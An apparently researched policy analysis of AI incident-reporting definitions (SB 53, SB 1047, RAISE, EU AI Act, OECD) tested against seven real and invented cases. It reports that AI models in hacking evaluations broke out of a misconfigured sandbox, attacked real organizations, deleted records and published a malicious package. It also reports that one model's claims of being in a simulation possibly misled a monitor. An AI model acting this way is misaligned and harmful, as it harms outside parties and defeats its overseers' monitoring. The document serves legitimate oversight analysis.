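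### Reporting the first case

Some diseases are so dangerous that the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations require countries to report even a single case. These include smallpox, SARS and new types of human influenza. Gomez and colleagues based a rule for immediate escalation on this requirement. They would apply their rule when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the harm.

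The rule works well for smallpox. The disease no longer occurs naturally, so one confirmed case is always important, and a laboratory can confirm it. The theft of a frontier model's weights is fairly similar because it should be rare and a developer can often establish that it happened.

Help with a weapon is harder to identify. A user who asks how a nerve agent works may be a terrorist, a student or a novelist, and the developer would have to judge whether the answer was expert-level assistance. A first-case rule that covered every suspicious conversation would produce mostly false alarms. A more practical rule would require a report when the developer has confirmed that the model gave such help and has evidence that the user was trying to make a weapon.

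### Three Mile Island

A definition based on harm in American nuclear law excluded the accident at Three Mile Island. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Pennsylvania power plant, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The Price-Anderson Act, which governs compensation for nuclear accidents, had a category for disasters called the "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declared one, victims would not have to prove negligence, though they would still have to prove their losses and what caused them. Illinois's SB 3444 would have done the opposite, making it harder to sue after a large enough disaster.

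The criteria date from 1968 and are still in force. eCFR's *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences*, from the government's online collection of federal regulations, sets out two tests, and an accident must meet both:

- **Release:** someone outside the plant received, or could have received, a radiation dose above a set limit, such as 20 rems to the whole body. Contamination of nearby property above certain levels also qualifies.
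- **Damage:** within 30 days, at least five people outside the plant died or went to hospital with clinical evidence of injury from the accident. Financial losses also qualify if they reach $2.5 million for one person or $5 million in total, or if at least 50 people lose $5,000 or more each and the total is at least $1 million.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission announced its decision almost 13 months after the accident, in its *Determination* (1980). It found that the accident had not met the release test. Its staff had calculated the dose for an imaginary person who kept moving to wherever the radiation was highest, and even that dose was well below the limits. The largest dose any real person received was probably about 0.075 rems, less than 1/250 of the whole-body limit. Because an accident had to meet both tests, the commission made no finding on damage. It acknowledged that the accident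 was "extraordinary" in the usual sense of the word.

By 2000, victims had received more than $70 million, mostly for evacuation costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Criteria for an Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence* (2000). That was more than 14 times the $5 million threshold, although there were no reported deaths or injuries. The commission had proposed looser criteria in 1985 but withdrew the proposal. Industry commenters had argued that Congress wanted the special rules only for exceptional accidents, because ordinary lawsuits could deal with the rest. One warned that a lower threshold would raise insurance premiums and might eventually make coverage unavailable.

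Those are reasonable arguments about compensation, but they have little to do with reporting. The definition determined how victims could sue, but regulators would have heard about the accident either way. They investigated it at length and changed how plants trained their operators. SB 53, by contrast, uses harm to decide what developers must report, so officials might never hear about a comparable near miss with an AI model.

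The release test counted doses that people could have received, but only from the radiation that escaped. It did not count the much larger amount that might have escaped if the reactor's containment had failed.

Nuclear regulators also had a workable way to decide when an incident ends. Their rules allow an event to consist of "one or more related happenings". The commission's staff treated 43 days of releases from Three Mile Island as one accident, which ended when the plant's discharges returned to normal levels. A court could similarly treat a model's thefts as one incident that lasts until someone stops the model.

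Reports of near misses help only if someone passes the lessons on. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the company that had designed both this reactor and the one at Three Mile Island warned colleagues about the mistake. The warning did not reach the operators in Pennsylvania, who later made the same mistake when the same type of valve stuck open there.

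### The case for waiting until someone is hurt

Reporting only actual harm keeps the number of reports manageable. Suppose people have a billion conversations a day with one company's models, and a safety filter flags one in a million as possible help with a weapon. If the company had to report every flag, it would file 1,000 reports a day, nearly all about harmless people. Sidhu and colleagues warn that developers already face a growing burden from checking automated alerts. A state office with a small staff would be worse at checking them, because it would know less about each conversation.

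A reporting duty is also clearer when it applies only after harm has occurred. People outside the company can verify a death or an injury, while identifying a near miss requires a judgment about what might have happened. Companies worry about being fined for such judgments. California trade associations told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that developers may not know all the facts within 15 days, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. Their objection would be stronger if developers also had to report events that hadn't hurt anyone.

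A badly designed reporting duty could discourage developers from monitoring their models, because the duty begins when a developer discovers an incident. Someone will notice a death whether or not the developer is watching, but often only the developer can detect that a model has tampered with its logs. A company that monitors its models closely will find more deception than a careless competitor, and will have more to report.

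Aviation deals with this by protecting people who report. American pilots and controllers can send confidential reports of near misses to NASA, which removes the names before sharing what it learns. If they report an unintentional violation within ten days, they can usually avoid a penalty. NASA receives around 100,000 reports a year, so a system can still be useful with that many reports if it has enough staff and does not have to treat each one as an emergency.

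SB 53 gives officials some information before anyone is hurt. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. The law also protects employees who manage these risks if they warn the attorney general that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. Such an employee could therefore lawfully disclose a dangerous theft of weights that the employer has no duty to report.

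The arguments for waiting are much weaker for stolen weights than for suspicious conversations. Thefts should be rare enough that reports of them wouldn't overwhelm anyone, and a developer can report a theft without predicting what the thieves will do with the model. The July draft of SB 53 would have required that report within 15 days.

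## The definitions applied to seven cases

The effect of changes in wording like those made to SB 53 is easiest to see by applying every text to the same events. Of the seven below, the first four are real and the last three are invented:

1. In 2026, Claude models broke into the systems of outside organizations during cybersecurity tests.
2. In November 2026, a string of technology outages hit large companies and government agencies, with no evidence that AI caused them.
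3. In autumn 2026, cyberattacks by people using AI agents rose sharply.
4. During the 2026 war on Iran, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab. Accounts of AI's part in it conflict.
5. A fault in driving software kills 60 people in separate crashes over five months.
6. A man with no scientific training grows a pathogen with expert-level help from a frontier model and sprays it in a shopping center. The pathogen has died in storage, and nobody falls ill.
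7. The pathogen survives, and the same release kills 45 people. Nobody else becomes seriously ill.

Each verdict assumes the text was in force where the event happened. In the three American columns, "report only" means the harm is too small for the main definition but the developer would still have to report the event. Systemic risk is a kind of danger, not an event, so that column shows whether the event reveals such a risk. Any verdict other than a plain yes or no is uncertain.

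| Case | SB 1047 | RAISE as passed | SB 53 and amended RAISE | EU serious incident | EU systemic risk | OECD AI disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Claude break-ins | Probably report only | Very probably report only | Probably no | Unclear | Probably yes | No |
| 2. November outages | No | No | No | No | Probably no | Probably no |
| 3. Autumn cyberattacks | Unclear | Perhaps report only, for some | Almost certainly no | Perhaps, for some | Unclear | Unclear |
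| 4. Minab school | Doubtful | Probably no | Almost certainly no | No | Probably no | Yes, if AI contributed |
| 5. Driving fault | Probably no | No | No | Yes | No | Probably no |
| 6. Failed release | Probably report only | Very probably report only | No | No | Yes | No |
| 7. Release that kills 45 | Probably yes | Very probably report only | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Very probably yes |

### The Claude break-ins

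*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents over seven test runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic had given its models a hacking exercise in which they had to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional company's computers. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

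Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that 15 real systems ran the package in about an hour, and that the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure. The four incidents do not include one that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers in that case had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

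The conduct fits SB 53 well, since each model carried out a cyberattack with nobody supervising it. But the harm doesn't meet the severity threshold, because nobody died and nothing in Anthropic's accounts suggests property damage close to $1 billion. The loss-of-control branch doesn't apply either, because it requires a death or a bodily injury.

The remaining branch, deception, is the only one that needs no victim. In AGORA's copy of the law, it is also the only branch with an exemption for evaluations, which covers only those designed to elicit deception. Anthropic's tests measured hacking, so a model that deceived Anthropic during one of them could still have triggered a report. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exemption too broadly when it states that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running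 when its models broke into Hugging Face.

Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, but some of its findings about Mythos 5 could be used to argue for a report. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite clear signs that it was not. Studies of its internal workings weakly suggested that some of these statements did not match its internal state. When Anthropic later ran a new monitor over the transcript, the monitor classified the environment as simulated because of the model's reasoning. The statements look something like deception that subverts monitoring if they contradicted the model's internal state, but were only mistakes if they matched it. The monitor was not in use during the incident, which also weakens the case for a report.

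The company has to make this judgment about its own model, and it may change its mind. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (a model's tendency to behave as its developer intends). In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. Anthropic had identified the first three incidents on 24 July, so a report filed within SB 53's 15-day deadline would have contained the milder account, although the law would have allowed the company to amend it.

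There is no public sign that anyone notified an authority under SB 53. In its July post, Anthropic said it had told Irregular (the partner that ran the test environment), the PyPI team and two of the three affected organizations, and was still trying to reach the third. It did not mention any public authority. Anthropic's Kyla Guru gave a similar list at a legislative hearing on 10 August, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the incidents. They may still have been reported voluntarily, but outsiders could not find out because Cal OES, the state's emergency office, accepts incident reports confidentially. OpenAI, by contrast, said it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about its own incident.

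Guru also told legislators that one of the models involved was not a frontier model. If she was using the term as the statute does, SB 53 would not have required a report on that model even if it had injured someone.

The first RAISE Act would very probably have required a report. The New York State Senate's text lists critical failures of technical controls as safety incidents, and an open internet connection in a hacking test is such a failure. The bill also required evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That evidence is strong, because when Anthropic recreated the scenario, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. The 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 27 July, three days before Anthropic told the public.

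SB 1047 had a similar list, but an incident counted only if it increased the risk of critical harm. Malicious code on 15 strangers' computers probably did increase that risk, though a developer could argue that a test only reveals an existing one. Senator Wiener told Mission Local he believed his vetoed bill would have covered the OpenAI hack, and the same reasoning would apply here.

Under the EU's definition, the download of user data might count as an infringement of fundamental rights, but the database held only several hundred rows, and the Commission's draft guidance requires "a large scale". A developer could also argue that the Act does not cover models still in testing. The break-ins point to a systemic risk because the Code of Practice lists large-scale cyberattacks, although Claude mostly exploited basic flaws such as weak passwords. They were not an AI disaster, because they did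 not disrupt any community.

### The November outages

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack caused them. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage.

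The causal clauses in the American texts exclude this case, because outages that no model contributed to don't count, however much they cost. The EU's definition requires an incident or malfunction of an AI system, and there was none. The disruption also ended, so it was not "irreversible".

An indirect link between AI and the National Security Agency's outage complicates the last two columns. Organizations are rushing to patch software flaws that AI has found, and the US director of national intelligence attributed the outage to such patching. The OECD's wording includes harm that an AI system's *use* indirectly leads to, so someone could trace the outage back to the model that found the flaw. But a model that correctly finds a flaw has not malfunctioned, and the engineers who installed the patch were a much closer cause. The pressure to patch quickly might be a systemic risk if it kept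 breaking essential services, but one outage is weak evidence of that.

### The autumn cyberattacks

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, CyberScoop, 2026). Attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and said good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

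Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, about eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month (Nippon.com, 2026, *Double Trouble*). AI is thought to have played a part in many of the breaches. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October (Newsweek, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...*).

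SB 53 fails to cover this wave for several reasons. The cheap open models were probably trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The attacks were separate incidents, and none is known to have caused $1 billion of property damage. People also chose the targets and may have supervised the work. Guru described a 2025 espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group had Claude do 80% to 90% of the work. If the people running such an attack use their 10% to 20% of the work to make the main decisions, their oversight is probably "meaningful".

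The first version of the RAISE Act listed "unauthorized use of a frontier model" among its safety incidents. That could cover the resold access, provided the model was large enough and the attacks showed an increased risk of critical harm. SB 1047 would have counted the combined damage from a series of attacks on critical infrastructure, with a threshold of $500 million. Nobody seems to have published a total for the damage, so it is unclear whether these attacks would have met that threshold.

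Under the EU's definition, a single attack could qualify if, for example, a hospital patient died or a city permanently lost its records. The developer of a downloaded model would rarely hear about such an attack. The wave of attacks might also fit the OECD's definition, which includes a series of events, but only if it disrupted the functioning of a community and not just of a few hundred companies.

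Whether this case counts as a systemic risk depends on the EU's requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. Once cheap models can do the same thing, a developer can argue that the risk is no longer specific to frontier models. A dangerous ability could therefore fall outside the definition just as it becomes common enough to cause widespread harm. The Code of Practice partly avoids this problem by requiring its signatories to address large-scale cyberattacks regardless.

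Attacks that involve AI are also difficult to count. In one night in late July, hackers broke into about 30 water systems in Minnesota. Guru told the committee that the hackers were not known to have used AI and could reach the equipment directly from the internet.

### The school in Minab

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. Maven, Palantir's military targeting system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026), press reports citing American officials attribute a strike on a school to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November.

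Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, 2026, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*).

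About 120 deaths exceed every casualty threshold in the American texts. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act exclude risk from "lawful activity of the federal government", so whether the exclusion applies depends on whether the strike was lawful. A state court would probably never have to decide that, because the strike falls outside the conduct clause. Nobody used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, no account suggests that a model evaded anyone's control, and according to Amodei, a person made the decision.

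The first RAISE Act had no exclusion for federal activity, so whether it would have covered this case depends on whether the human intervention was "meaningful". A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Many teams would have worked in parallel, so each may have had much longer per target, but if an official approved a list without checking it, that would be hard to call meaningful. SB 1047's definition of critical harm also had no such exclusion, and it required only that human oversight be "limited". Its catch-all for other grave harms might also have applied. Both bills would still have required proof that a model caused or materially enabled the deaths, which is disputed.

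The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems insofar as people use them exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Without that exclusion, a single death that the system indirectly led to would have met the Act's definition of a serious incident. The exclusion covers AI systems, not models, so Claude's developer would keep its general duties on systemic risk. But outdated intelligence and ignored warnings can cause a disaster with much simpler software, so it is hard to call the risk specific to high-impact capabilities.

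The OECD's definition has no military exclusion. If AI contributed to the deaths, even indirectly, they were a serious AI incident. The loss of about 120 children at one school would almost certainly disrupt a community and test its ability to cope.

### Sixty deaths in separate crashes

Suppose driving software fails to notice stationary trucks at dusk, and 60 people die in separate crashes. SB 53 excludes these crashes for three reasons. The software is not a foundation model, which must be designed for general use. The deaths exceed the law's threshold of 50, but they did not arise from a single incident, unless a court treated the shared fault as one. And failing to notice a truck is not among the kinds of conduct the law lists.

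RAISE as passed and SB 1047 were not limited to general-purpose models, so either could have covered an unusually large driving model. RAISE would still have excluded the crashes because 60 deaths fall short of its threshold of 100. Under SB 1047, a lawyer could have called 60 deaths "mass casualties", but the model's conduct also had to be something that would be a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it. A driver who overlooks a truck at dusk is usually just careless, so the crashes would probably not have qualified. This would be true even if the manufacturer had known about the fault and hidden it, because the clause concerns the model's conduct rather than the company's.

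The EU's definition covers every fatal crash. But Article 73 does not apply to cars, so the manufacturer would report the deaths under other laws. The crashes would probably not count as an AI disaster, because ambulances and hospitals deal with collisions every day. About 39,000 people die on American roads each year, or 60 in just over half a day.

These deaths still need to be investigated, and the faulty vehicles need to be recalled. In 2021 American car safety regulators ordered companies with automated driving systems to report serious crashes, so a law on catastrophic risk would add very little.

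### A release that fails, and one that kills 45

The failed release shows the clearest gap in SB 53. The model gave expert-level help with a biological weapon and someone used the weapon, but the developer does not have to report the attempt because it caused no harm. This is true even though the developer's safety plan should have addressed the risk beforehand.

The history of the Aum Shinrikyo cult is a reason to want the report. In the summer of 1993 the cult sprayed anthrax from the roof of its building in Tokyo. It used a harmless vaccine strain, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. Less than two years later it released sarin on the Tokyo subway.

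RAISE as passed would very probably have required a report of the failed release, either as a critical failure of the model's safeguards or as unauthorized use. SB 1047 probably would have too. An attacker who learns that his first batch died in storage may well succeed with a second, so the attempt increases the risk. The EU's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, so it excludes the release. The EU's definition of systemic risk covers it, since the Code of Practice names biological risks. Under the OECD's definitions, the release would be a "serious AI hazard" but not a disaster.

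If the same release kills 45 people, the EU's serious-incident definition applies, and the OECD's very probably does. SB 1047 gave no number for "mass casualties", but few judges would say 45 deaths from a biological weapon fell short. A federal law on help for local police defines "mass killings" as three or more killings. RAISE as passed would have required a report, although 45 deaths is less than half its threshold for critical harm.

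SB 53 is unclear here. A court could read "materialization" narrowly and excuse the developer from reporting 45 deaths from a biological attack, but it would be under great pressure to choose the broad reading, in which the attack itself is enough to require a report.

The case is also somewhat artificial, because attacks that kill 45 people usually leave other victims badly ill. Six such survivors would bring the total to 51, enough to meet SB 53's threshold. In the 2001 anthrax letter attacks, 11 people developed inhalation anthrax and five of them died. At that rate, 45 deaths would mean about 99 serious cases, nearly double SB 53's threshold and one short of the first RAISE Act's.

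### Sorting the results

The outages and the driving fault are routine, while the break-ins and both releases are dangerous because a capable model attacked strangers or helped someone else try to. The autumn cyberattacks are harder to classify. The table counts them as dangerous, which gives more weight to the FBI's warning about critical infrastructure than to the British finding that the methods were old. Minab is not in the table. If investigators confirm that AI contributed, probably none of the binding texts covers it, though mostly because they leave military decisions to other laws.

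A correct separation means that the text includes a dangerous event, even if only as something to report, or leaves out a routine one.

| Text | Routine accidents caught | Dangerous events missed | Correct separations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | None | Perhaps the cyberattacks | Break-ins, outages, driving fault, both releases |
| RAISE as passed | None | Perhaps most of the cyberattacks | Break-ins, outages, driving fault, both releases |
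| SB 53 and amended RAISE | None | Break-ins, cyberattacks, failed release, perhaps the 45 deaths | Outages, driving fault |
| EU serious incident | Driving fault | Failed release, perhaps the break-ins and most cyberattacks | Outages, the 45 deaths |
| EU systemic risk | None | Perhaps the cyberattacks | Break-ins, outages, driving fault, both releases |
| OECD AI disaster | None | Break-ins, failed release, perhaps the cyberattacks | Outages, driving fault, the 45 deaths |

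Nearly all the cases SB 53 misses fall outside it because the law requires completed harm. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that the law leaves "gaping holes" in what the state can learn about a serious cyberattack. A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make AI companies report every security breach. Both can be right, since a law could require reports of autonomous break-ins without covering every stolen password. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists getting the government enough information on serious incidents among California's remaining tasks.

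Seven chosen cases can show how the definitions work, but not their error rates. Three are invented, and two of those are deliberately close to a threshold. The selection also favors SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act. Their incident lists are well suited to near misses, but they might also have caught minor control failures, and none of the seven cases is one.

Anthropic's search for further break-ins suggests how many minor events there could be. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and the first stage flagged 9.2 million. A closer review found the same four incidents, which occurred across seven test runs, and no others as serious.
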